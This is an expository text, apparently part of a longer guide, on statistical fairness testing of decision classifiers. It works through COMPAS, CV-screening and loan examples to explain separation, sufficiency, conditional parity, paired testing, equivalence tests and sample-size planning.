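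| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

A "positive" from COMPAS is a higher-risk rating, which is bad for the defendant, unlike a positive in the CV example. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to get a higher-risk rating as white defendants who didn't. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, but ProPublica was judging COMPAS by separation and Northpointe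 by sufficiency. COMPAS could not have satisfied both criteria because the base rates differed, with 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffending.

However, the identity didn't require a gap as large as the one COMPAS had. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, instead of 1.9. Northpointe could also have narrowed the gap by letting the predictive values differ somewhat. Chouldechova considers this the best option in at least some cases, and shows that even small differences in predictive value leave much more room to bring the error rates together. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal would have been much worse, because COMPAS would have had to rate about 70% of black reoffenders as low risk, instead of 28%.

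The gap remained after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 1.7 times as high for black defendants as for white ones.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later identified a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year data sets, which many researchers have used to test fairness methods.

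### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute treated a new arrest as a new crime, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates differ even where the true rates don't, and the error rates and predictive values are wrong too.

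The same thing can happen with CVs. Suppose that half the women are qualified, just like the men, but managers wrongly labelled 80 of the 400 qualified women as unqualified. A screener trained on these labels may treat those 80 women like other applicants labelled unqualified and shortlist 10% of them, or 8. The tester, using the managers' labels, finds a true positive rate of 70% for both sexes, but the actual rate for women is 232 out of 400, or 58%. The screener has reproduced the managers' bias, and the tester finds perfect separation because the test uses the same labels.

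Independence avoids this problem because it does not use the label. The gap in selection rates is 6 points whatever the managers thought. This is probably the best argument for independence, and it is strongest where the outcome is someone's opinion, such as a performance rating. Loan repayment is more objective, although a borrower's ability to repay may depend on the terms the bank offered.

Changing the data to equalise base rates isn't a reliable remedy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications. An employer could check its labels more directly by asking assessors to rate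 a random sample of CVs again without knowing the applicants' sex, and comparing the two sets of ratings.

### When nobody knows the outcomes of rejected people

Most employers never find out whether the people they rejected were qualified, and banks don't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. These employers can still compare selection rates, which require no outcomes, and positive predictive values, which require outcomes only for people on the shortlist, but they cannot calculate the other three rates in the CV table.

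Calculating the true positive rate only among the people the screener accepted gives 100% for both sexes, because everyone in that set was accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap is therefore always zero, however unfair the decisions are. If the employer makes no assumptions about the people it rejected, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 37% to 100% for men and from 30% to 100% for women. The lower figures apply if everyone rejected was qualified.

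Lenders face this problem whenever they test a model on past borrowers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that such tests may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people judges denied bail would not have reoffended.

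A second model can estimate the missing outcomes, a practice lenders call reject inference. Chhun and colleagues report mixed success with it. Errors in the estimates can change the result of the fairness test. Suppose the second model correctly estimates that 180 of the rejected men are qualified, but estimates that only 60 of the rejected women are, when the true number is 96. The women's true positive rate then appears to be 224 out of 284, or 79%, and the tester would report a 9-point advantage for women that doesn't exist.

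Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion depends on the second model's error among rejected people and on how many people the classifier rejects. They also show that the true gap in overall accuracy is guaranteed to be within the tolerance if the estimated gap and the distortion are each no more than half the tolerance. The conditions are stricter for true positive rates. The tester still has to estimate the distortion without seeing the rejected people's outcomes.

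Collecting some of the missing outcomes is more reliable. The employer could interview 100 randomly chosen women from the 528 it rejected. If 18 were qualified, the 95% confidence interval for the women's true positive rate would run from roughly 62% to 80%. That is still wide, but much narrower than 30% to 100%. The employer might also hire a few of the women it interviews.

### The case for and against each criterion

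Chhun and colleagues use an invented example of 200 loan applicants to compare the three criteria. In group A, 80 out of 100 would repay, and in group B, 50 out of 100 would. The bank imposes one criterion at a time.

| Criterion imposed | Loans (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Positive predictive value (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 60 / 60 | 75% / 100% | 0% / 20% | 100% / 83% |
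| Separation | 74 / 50 | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% | 97% / 90% |
| Sufficiency | 80 / 40 | 95% / 76% | 20% / 4% | 95% / 95% |

Group B gets 60, 50 or 40 loans, depending on the criterion. The table is less useful for comparing what the criteria cost the bank, because only the first row is based on the assumption that the bank can tell exactly who will repay.

Under independence, the bank turns away 20 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 10 in group B who will default. Critics object that this helps neither the bank nor those 10 borrowers, who end up in debt. A bank could also satisfy independence by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other. The second group would then default more often, which might make later lenders more reluctant to accept its members. Supporters reply that the differences in repayment result from historical disadvantages, such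 as unequal access to education and jobs, and that basing loans on these differences will preserve them.

Separation takes account of who would repay, so it avoids most of these objections. It also shows which group the classifier's mistakes affect most. Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that it penalises models that work well only for the majority, which gives developers a reason to collect better data about everyone else. But separation often requires a different cut-off for each group, so two people with the same estimated risk can get different decisions. It also usually makes the model less accurate overall, and it gives equal importance to equalising both kinds of error, although refusing a good borrower and lending to a bad one do very different kinds of harm.

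Sufficiency is attractive mainly because it makes a decision mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if it doesn't, the people who use the scores have an incentive to treat the groups differently. A recruiter who learned that 87.5% of the shortlisted men but only 82.4% of the shortlisted women were qualified might start to give less weight to a woman's place on the shortlist. However, sufficiency does little to protect qualified people in the group with the lower base rate. In the loan example, the bank refuses 12 of the 50 good borrowers in group B, but only 4 of the 80 in group A. Ordinary training also tends to produce roughly calibrated scores, so a provider that reports only calibration may not have done much about fairness.

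### Choosing a criterion when the law names none

The AI Act does not name a fairness metric. Chhun and colleagues conclude that French and EU law do not appear to require equal selection rates in finance. For example, the Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* ruling stops insurers from using sex to set prices, but men and women can pay different average premiums because of other, justified risk factors. A gap in selection rates can still matter in a discrimination case.

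Chhun and colleagues suggest using independence only when the groups have similar risk. Otherwise, the choice between separation and sufficiency depends on the reason for the difference and on which mistakes matter more. Sufficiency suits a bank that wants to treat the difference as genuine risk and worries mainly about lending to people who can't repay. If the bank suspects that the difference reflects past injustice and worries mainly about excluding good borrowers, separation is more suitable.

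This advice seems right if the recorded outcomes are accurate. If past injustice has also distorted the outcomes, as with the managers who marked women down, a test of separation will be distorted too. Independence is then the more informative criterion, because the recorded base rates differ and nobody knows how much of the difference is real.

Adding more criteria does not avoid the choice. Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can certify fairness, because whenever the data of two groups differ, a classifier can pass every test on the list and fail another. This holds even when the base rates are equal. But they count any difference in the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences nobody would care about, so a short list of well-justified criteria is still useful.

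When a CV screener makes a mistake, the employer wastes an interview if the applicant was wrongly shortlisted, but the applicant loses the chance of a job if wrongly rejected. This is a good reason to give true positive rates more weight than predictive values, if the employer trusts its labels and has outcomes for at least a sample of the people it rejected. Otherwise, selection rates are the safer basis for the test. Either way, the tester should report every rate the data support.

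## Comparing like with like

The selection rates of 40% and 34% in the CV example compare all the men with all the women, although they did not all apply for the same job. Suppose the employer was hiring for a competitive graduate scheme and for jobs in its branches.

| Job stream | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate scheme | 200 of 800 (25%) | 132 of 600 (22%) | 3 points |
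| Branch jobs | 280 of 400 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0 points |
| Both streams | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 272 of 800 (34%) | 6 points |

The overall gap is larger than the gap in either stream because 75% of the women applied for the graduate scheme, compared with 67% of the men. If the screener had shortlisted women for the scheme at the men's rate, it would have chosen 18 more women, but the overall gap would still have been 3.75 points because of where people applied.

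The 3-point gap is also weaker evidence than the 6-point gap. If the screener treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap of at least 3 points among the 1,400 graduate applicants about 19% of the time.

### Conditional parity

Conditional parity means equal selection rates across groups among people with the same value of a factor the tester accepts as legitimate. If Z is the factor, P(D = 1 | G, Z = z) must be the same in every group for each value z. The screener meets this condition for branch jobs but not for the graduate scheme.

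Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, argue that every claim of discrimination implies such a comparison. A consultant who complains that her firm treats her worse than men in the same position accepts that it may treat people in other positions differently. Independence and separation, described in the previous section, are special cases of conditional parity. Independence holds no factor constant, and separation holds the true outcome constant. If a classifier's scores satisfy conditional parity, so do decisions made by applying any single cut-off to everyone.

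Neither conditional parity nor independence implies the other. A screener could select men and women at the same rate within each stream and still have an overall gap. It could also favour men in one stream and women in the other and have no overall gap.

In the best-known real case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programs in 1973. When researchers compared men and women department by department, they found a small advantage for women. Women's overall admission rate was lower because they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

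Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, show how to calculate the part of a gap that a factor explains. For each value of the factor, they average the men's and women's selection rates and treat the result as the rate that everyone should have had. Then

explained gap = sum over z of [P(z | men) − P(z | women)] × average rate for z.

The average rates in the CV example are 23.5% and 70%, so the job stream explains 3.9 of the 6 points and leaves 2.1 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues don't use the more obvious measure, the selection rate of all applicants in a stream, because discrimination against women would lower that rate most in streams where most applicants are women. Part of the discrimination would then look like tougher competition.

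### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a related measure as standard statistical evidence for discrimination cases in the EU. It compares the make-up of the people who got the favourable output with the make-up of those who did not. They consider this comparison closest to the best practice of the Court of Justice. Like selection rates, the measure can be calculated without knowing the true outcomes.

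A protected group faces demographic disparity if its share of the people rejected (D) is greater than its share of the people selected (A). Women are 42.3% of the rejected applicants (528 of 1,248) and 36.2% of the shortlisted applicants (272 of 752), a disparity of 6.1 percentage points.

For conditional demographic disparity, the tester repeats the comparison among people who share a legitimate factor:

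| Job stream | Women's share of rejected | Women's share of shortlisted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate scheme | 468 of 1,068 (43.8%) | 132 of 332 (39.8%) | 4.1 points |
| Branch jobs | 60 of 180 (33.3%) | 140 of 420 (33.3%) | 0 points |

Strictly, a disparity for any value of the factor counts. But a tester who searches many small categories will find some disparities by chance, so Wachter and colleagues recommend an average weighted by the number of applicants. Here the average is (1,400 × 4.1 + 600 × 0) / 2,000, or about 2.8 points. If there was convincing evidence of bias against a particular group before anyone looked at the statistics, they recommend examining that group separately, so that averaging doesn't hide a disparity.

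In published admissions figures for six Berkeley departments, women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted. When the method conditions on department, the weighted figures are 40% and 42%, slightly in the women's favour.

Disparities in different streams can cancel out in the average, so it is worth reporting each stream as well.

The measure also shrinks when the protected group is small. If women were 5% of the applicants but the selection rates were still 40% and 34%, the overall disparity would fall from 6.1 points to 1.2. Wachter and colleagues reject another test used by courts partly on the grounds that it protects minorities less the smaller they are, and their measure is open to a similar objection. It still shows which group is behind, but a tester should report selection rates alongside it.

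### When the factor carries the discrimination

Holding a factor constant removes its effect from the comparison, even if that effect is the problem. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this included-variable bias. Their example is the Duke Power Company, which began requiring a high school diploma for promotion in 1955, making far fewer black employees eligible. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and that the rule was unlawful.

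Suppose 60% of the white employees and 20% of the black employees had a diploma, and the company promoted half of those with a diploma and nobody else. The promotion rates would be 30% for white employees and 10% for black employees. A tester who compared only people with the same education would find equal rates for both groups, 50% with a diploma and 0% without, which is perfect conditional parity. The company would pass the test because the tester held constant the requirement that excluded people.

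Even the job stream could hide discrimination. It seems a reasonable factor to consider if applicants chose freely between the graduate scheme and the branch jobs. But if the employer had advertised the branch jobs mainly to men, it would have helped push women towards the more competitive graduate scheme, and the stream would be a poor justification for the gap.

Leaving out a factor can be just as misleading. If a bank considers applicants' payment history but the tester has no record of it, a difference in payment history can look like discrimination. Adding every available factor doesn't solve this, because some will be stand-ins for the protected attribute.

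Jung and colleagues propose a compromise called risk-adjusted regression. For the CV screener, it would work like this:

1. Use everything known about the applicants, including their sex, to estimate each one's probability of being qualified.
2. Compare the selection rates of men and women who have the same estimated probability, without holding anything else constant.
3. Calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence the results to change the conclusion.

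A diploma then counts only to the extent that it predicts good work. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The disparities were considerably larger than those from an ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded factor. In hiring, though, any bias in the record of who was qualified also biases the method's results.

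### Who has to justify the factor

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that conditional parity lets decision-makers game the system, and recommends leaving the choice of factors to domain experts or lawyers. Žliobaitė and colleagues also want the law or experts to choose. They suggest that working hours may explain a difference in pay between men and women, but that being a "husband" or a "wife" should not, because it is another way of recording sex. Wachter and colleagues leave the decision to the courts, case by case, because otherwise developers would in effect decide which disparities are legal.

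The employer has to justify the factor if a case reaches court. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain that once there is enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, who must show that the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A strong correlation between the factor and the outcome is not enough to justify using it. Past salary, for example, predicts what a new employee will accept, but Weerts and colleagues note that basing pay on it tends to perpetuate the gender pay gap.

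Providers have to choose their factors long before any court does. Before running the test, a provider should write down why the job requires the factor. It should also report the unconditional gap of 6 points, so that anyone who rejects the factor can still see it.

### Criticism of the measure

*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) tested how forcing a classifier towards equal selection rates affects conditional demographic disparity. Both measures were expressed as ratios, with 1 as perfect fairness.

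| Data and protected attribute | Factor held constant | Ratio of selection rates | Conditional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | Earlier convictions | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.58 |
| COMPAS, race | Earlier convictions | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| Census incomes, sex | Education | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.62 |
| Law school admissions, race | Grades | 0.51 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.71 |

On COMPAS, making the overall rates slightly more equal made the conditional comparison much worse. On the other two datasets, both improved. The CV example shows how one can improve while the other worsens. The employer could equalise the overall rates by shortlisting 48 more women for the graduate scheme, but women's selection rate there would then rise to 30%, 5 points above the men's.

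Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues also treat the difference between the two ratios as the part of the disparity that the factor explains. This seems doubtful, because the ratios differ even when no factor is held constant. If a classifier selects 90% of one group and 80% of another of the same size, the ratio of selection rates is 0.89. The second group makes up 47% of the people selected and 67% of those rejected, and the ratio of those shares is 0.71. The fall from 0.83 to 0.58 on COMPAS doesn't depend on this interpretation, because both figures are values of the conditional measure.

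They acknowledge that they chose the factors arbitrarily, without expert advice, and that a factor such as grades may reflect historical inequality. They think an organisation that wants to give a disadvantaged group equal access regardless of grades should use the unconditional measure.

Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025) object in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* that the measure overlooks economic privilege. They trained a classifier to predict high incomes at nearly equal rates for men and women in the same occupation. Among the 5% of people with the largest capital gains, it predicted a high income for 90% of men and 86% of women, compared with 24% of men and 22% of women among everyone else. But people with large capital gains are likely to have high incomes anyway, and a test for sex discrimination can't reasonably be expected to find a disparity by wealth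 unless the tester also compares groups by wealth. The EU's equality directives do not protect economic status, although ten member states protect it in some form.

Iritie and Lenders (2024), in *From Laws to Algorithms*, make the more basic objection that the measure treats everyone with the same value of the factor as similar. Two applicants for the graduate scheme may share that value but have little else in common. The tester can group people by several factors at once, but then has to decide how many groups to form and how much weight to give each factor.

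These criticisms are strongest against using the measure as an automatic verdict, which Wachter and colleagues never proposed. They describe it as an early warning system that cannot show whether a disparity is illegal or justified. Someone still has to choose the factor, however, and leaving that choice to the courts does little to help a provider who has to test a system now.

### Changing only the protected attribute

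A paired test makes the comparison as close as possible. The tester runs the classifier on an application, changes only the protected attribute, runs it again and checks whether the output changes. In their work on testing software for discrimination, Galhotra and colleagues automated this procedure in a tool called Themis.

The tester gives Themis the software, a list of the input fields with their permitted values, the protected attributes to examine, a confidence level and a margin of error. Themis then works as follows:

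1. It fills in every field at random to create an application.
2. It runs the software on that application and on versions that differ only in the protected attributes.
3. If any of these changes the output, it counts the application as a case of causal discrimination.
4. It repeats this until the margin of error, z × √(p(1 − p) / r), is small enough. Here p is the share of applications counted so far, r is their number, and z depends on the confidence level.

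About 660 random applications are enough, even in the worst case, for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence. The test needs no true outcomes, because it only checks whether the software's two outputs match.

Themis also calculates a group score, the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates when the other fields are random. In theory, the group score can't exceed the causal score, but the causal score can be much higher because a classifier may favour men on some applications and women on others.

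Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight systems, trained on census or credit data. Developers had designed 12 of them to avoid discrimination by sex or race. One of these, a decision tree meant to be fair to both sexes, had a group score of 0.52% for sex, but changing the sex altered the output for 11.27% of the applications. Its causal score for race was 38.4%. Another version, designed to be fair by race, had a causal score of 34.5% for sex. Most of the ordinary systems discriminated less than those designed for fairness. Evidently, a model can still use an attribute after the group disparity on it is removed, and removing that disparity can increase discrimination on another attribute.

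The percentages describe possible inputs, not real people. Random applications can include a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, and a classifier's behaviour on such cases may not matter. The employer could instead run the screener twice on each of its 2,000 real applications. Galhotra and colleagues allow this approach, but warn that testing a narrower set of inputs can miss discrimination that would affect other applicants.

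### Finding similar people in the data

Situation testing traditionally compares pairs of people who are alike except for a protected attribute. Researchers have adapted it to recorded decisions by looking for real applicants who resemble each other. This works even if the tester cannot run the software.

Iritie and Lenders describe a version by Lenders and Calders in which the tester takes a rejected woman, finds a fixed number of men most similar to her and counts how many of them the employer accepted. A program learns how much weight to give each feature when measuring similarity. A feature gets a high weight if it helps to separate accepted from rejected people within each sex, and little or no weight if it is related to the decisions only through sex.

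Iritie and Lenders make two main changes. They include everyone within a certain distance instead of a fixed number of people, which keeps out distant neighbours, and they subtract the acceptance rate of similar women from that of similar men. Suppose a rejected woman has 40 similar men, 20 of them shortlisted, and 30 similar women, 6 of them shortlisted. Her score is 50% − 20%, or 30 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 51 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. People with too few similar applicants get no score, which is a serious limitation if men and women have very different careers.

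Learning the weights from past decisions also brings back the *Griggs* problem. If an employer promoted only people with diplomas, having a diploma would predict promotion within each race, so it would get a high weight. The test would then mostly compare people with the same education and find nothing wrong.

### Why a model that ignores sex passes

A screener that never receives applicants' sex automatically passes the paired test and satisfies fairness through unawareness. Ritov and colleagues explain this in terms of conditional parity, meaning that the model selects men and women at equal rates when all their other inputs are identical. But if those inputs include stand-ins for the protected attribute, the tester learns nothing from these equal rates.

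Suppose the screener deducts points for career breaks, and women have more of them. Rerunning all 2,000 applications with each applicant's sex switched would not change any decisions, and women would still have a selection rate of 34%.

Galhotra and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank's software considers only income and savings when deciding on loans. If older customers have more of both, they get more loans, although the software ignores age. With random inputs, Themis would find no gap between age groups, even on its group score, because it chooses age independently of income and savings. Only a comparison of selection rates among real customers would reveal the gap. Galhotra and colleagues also cite the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose where to offer free same-day delivery. It did not consider race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often while including every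 neighbourhood around them.

A paired test is still useful, because it can reveal that a classifier uses sex even when the selection rates are equal. For a CV screener, the tester has to change every part of the application that states the applicant's sex, including names and pronouns. Indirect clues are harder, because someone has to decide whether to treat a mention of a women's football team as information about the applicant's sex or about her experience.

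Counterfactual fairness also changes the features that sex has influenced. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that this requires knowing how sex affects each feature. The tester would have to estimate how long a particular woman's career break would have been if she had been a man. It is usually easier to ask the employer why the job requires an unbroken career.

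## Setting the tolerance and deciding pass or fail

The CV screener shortlisted 40% of the men and 34% of the women, but with a different 2,000 applicants the gap would have been a little larger or smaller than 6 points. A tester has to allow for this sampling error when judging how the screener treats applicants in general, but not when describing what happened to these 2,000 people.

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For the gap between the two selection rates, it is

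√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,200 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 800) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 9.6 points. The formula treats the applications as independent, so someone who applied for five vacancies should not count as five people.

### Why a non-significant gap is not evidence of fairness

A significance test, such as the chi-square test of the score bands, starts by assuming that the true gap is zero. For two selection rates, the tester can divide the measured gap by its standard error. The result, z, is about 2.7 here, above the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

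If the employer had tested only 300 men and 200 women, with the same selection rates, the standard error would double, z would fall to 1.4, and the employer could truthfully report that it had found no significant difference. But the 90% confidence interval would run from −1 to 13 points, so the true gap could be twice the measured one. With 200,000 applicants, a gap of 0.6 points would be as statistically significant as the 6-point gap is in the original sample, although few people would consider it important.

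A company that only has to avoid a significant result therefore has a reason to test as few people as possible. Chhun and colleagues recommend that whenever a test finds no significant gap for a group, the report should give the smallest gap the test could have detected. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, that is about 2.8 standard errors. In the CV example, this is 6 points for all women but about 10 points for the 200 women over 50.

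### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The tester assumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the system passes only if the data make this implausible. The usual method, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two versions of a drug are equivalent. With a tolerance of 10 points, it works like this:

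1. Fix the tolerance and the acceptable risk of a wrong pass, usually 5%.
2. Test whether women could really be 10 or more points behind men. The measured gap is 4 points short of that limit, and 4 / 2.2 is about 1.8. This exceeds 1.645, so the tester can rule it out.
3. Test whether women could really be 10 or more points ahead. The measured gap is 16 points away from that limit, or 7.3 standard errors, so the tester can rule this out too.
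4. Pass the system only if both tests succeed.

Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10 gives the same answer. The same interval can be used to decide a fail, which requires the whole interval to lie outside the tolerance.

| Tolerance | Where the interval of 2.4 to 9.6 lies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Entirely within the tolerance | Pass |
| 5 points | Partly within it, partly beyond it | Undecided |
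| 2 points | Entirely beyond it | Fail |

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, call the middle verdict "Insufficient Information" and stress that it is not a pass.

The result also depends on the confidence level. A 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points, so the screener would neither pass nor fail at any of the three tolerances.

An undecided verdict is inconvenient, but a forced pass or fail would often be arbitrary. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes rerunning the same models under different numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic. The pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the 5-point limit, and in none of the 43 cases where it didn't. Retraining can also change the measured gap, because training involves random choices. Chhun and colleagues therefore advise companies that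 train their own models to train them several times and report the variation.

Anterior, a company, tested its own software for prior authorization, in which an American health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to cover it. The software either recommends approval or refers the case to a person. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases, using a tolerance of 5 points set in advance. The software disagreed with the nurses in 5.8% of women's cases and 6.3% of men's, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points. The software passed for sex, age and socioeconomic status. Only 920 cases recorded the patient's race, and the interval for race, after adjustment for the medical guideline and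 the patient's sex, ran from −4.7 to 5.5 points. The measured difference was tiny, but the paper rightly called the result for race inconclusive because the interval extended beyond the 5-point tolerance.

Their tolerance looks too generous, though. With error rates around 6%, it would allow the software to err almost twice as often for one group as for another. The error rate also combines wrong approvals with unnecessary referrals, so opposite disparities in the two could cancel out.

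### How many people the test needs

The power of an equivalence test is the probability that a system within the tolerance actually passes. With two groups of equal size and no true gap, the number of people required in each group is

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²,

where p is the selection rate, δ is the tolerance, z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a wrong pass, and z₂ is 1.28 for 80% power. With p = 0.376 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1,600. The employer's 1,200 men and 800 women are too few. Even a screener with no gap at all would have had only a 46% chance of passing at 5 points.

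The test needs more people if there is a true gap, because the sample size depends on the distance between the gap and the tolerance. For a true gap of 3 points and a tolerance of 5, δ in the formula becomes 0.02 and z₂ becomes 0.84, which gives about 7,300 people per group. Huang and Hooker's planning formula uses 0.84 even when there is no gap, as if the system could fail in only one direction. For the CV example, their formula gives about 1,160 people per group, which would result in a real power of 60% instead of 80%.

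Tests of error rates usually need still more people, because only some members of each group count towards a given rate. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risks, estimated by simulation that 8,000 people per group would give a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. None of its 78 subgroups had that many, and the median subgroup had 308 people.

### When the software is not random

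Insurance prices are harder to test than shortlists because an auditor normally wants to compare people with the same risk. The standard method is regression, in which the auditor fits a simple formula that predicts each price from a few legitimate factors and the protected attribute. The coefficient on the protected attribute is the price gap that remains after accounting for those factors.

Huang and Hooker show that the usual standard error for this coefficient can be wrong when software sets the prices. The usual calculation treats the differences between actual and predicted prices as random noise, equally large everywhere. But an insurer's software always gives the same customer the same quote. The differences exist because the insurer's formula is more complicated than the auditor's, and they may be larger in some neighbourhoods than others.

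In symbols, X is the table of factors, xᵢ is its entry for case i, and rᵢ is the difference between the actual and predicted price. The usual formula for the variance (the square of the standard error) uses the average squared difference, σ²:

σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹.

The correct formula uses each case's own difference:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹.

Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator and have long used it for data with uneven noise. Huang and Hooker recommend a version called HC3, which also enlarges the differences for cases with unusual characteristics. For a plain comparison of two selection rates, the standard error at the start of this section doesn't need this correction because it already uses each group's own variation.

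They tried the method on car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 Illinois insurers in 923 ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Premiums averaged $482 in the 104 ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white, 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere. Average insurance losses differed by only 12%.

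After adjusting for losses and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker found that all 34 insurers charged $34 to $158 more a year in minority ZIP codes. The corrected standard errors ranged from 31% smaller to 78% larger than the usual ones, but the gaps were so large that they were significant with either.

The choice of tolerance made far more difference. Huang and Hooker used two, and an insurer had to meet both:

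| Tolerance | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Price gap below $18.51 (5% of the average premium) | 0 | 0 | 34 |

They correctly report that all 34 insurers failed under their rule, but half failed only because of the 5% limit and would have passed a test of the ratio alone.

The correction mattered much more in their test for proxy discrimination, where a factor such as local losses partly stands in for race. The auditor runs the regression with and without the minority indicator and checks how much the coefficient on losses changes. The usual formula treats the two coefficients as independent, but both are estimated from the same quotes, so most of their sampling error is shared and cancels out in the difference. The correction made the standard errors 92% smaller on average and raised the number of insurers with a significant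 change from 0 to 34. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 whose coefficient changed by more than 10%, a threshold they describe as their own judgement.

This second finding adds less than it seems to. In a linear regression, the change in the coefficient always equals the remaining price gap multiplied by a number that depends only on how losses and minority status are related across ZIP codes. Based on their published results, that number is about 0.09 for each insurer they discuss in detail, so any of these insurers with a price gap had to show a change in the coefficient too.

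Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a judgment of any insurer. The data describe neighbourhoods rather than individual customers, the loss figures are from 2012–2014 while the quotes are from 2017, and insurers may use legitimate factors that the regression leaves out. The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis partly because average losses in an area are a poor substitute for an insurer's own risk model. The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because the method treats ZIP codes as independent, while neighbouring ZIP codes often have similar prices.

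### Who has to prove what

In an equivalence test, the company has to show that its system is within the tolerance. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead assume that the system is within the tolerance until the data show otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on whoever alleges a violation.

Both approaches can use the same confidence interval, which here runs from 2.4 to 9.6 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the whole interval has to be below 5 to pass the screener and above 5 to certify a violation. The interval contains 5, so neither an employer that has to prove fairness nor a regulator that has to prove a violation has done so.

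Huang and Hooker argue that the burden of proof belongs on the company because it controls the system. The company can also usually collect more data, and an equivalence test gives it a reason to do so. The draft European standard on bias also puts the burden on the company. The main drawback is that a small employer with 100 applicants a year can hardly ever pass, however fair its software is. For a product with many customers, the provider can solve this by pooling their data. A regulator should need stronger evidence than an inconclusive test before fining a company or publicly accusing it of a violation, and for that purpose the approach of Tang and colleagues seems right.

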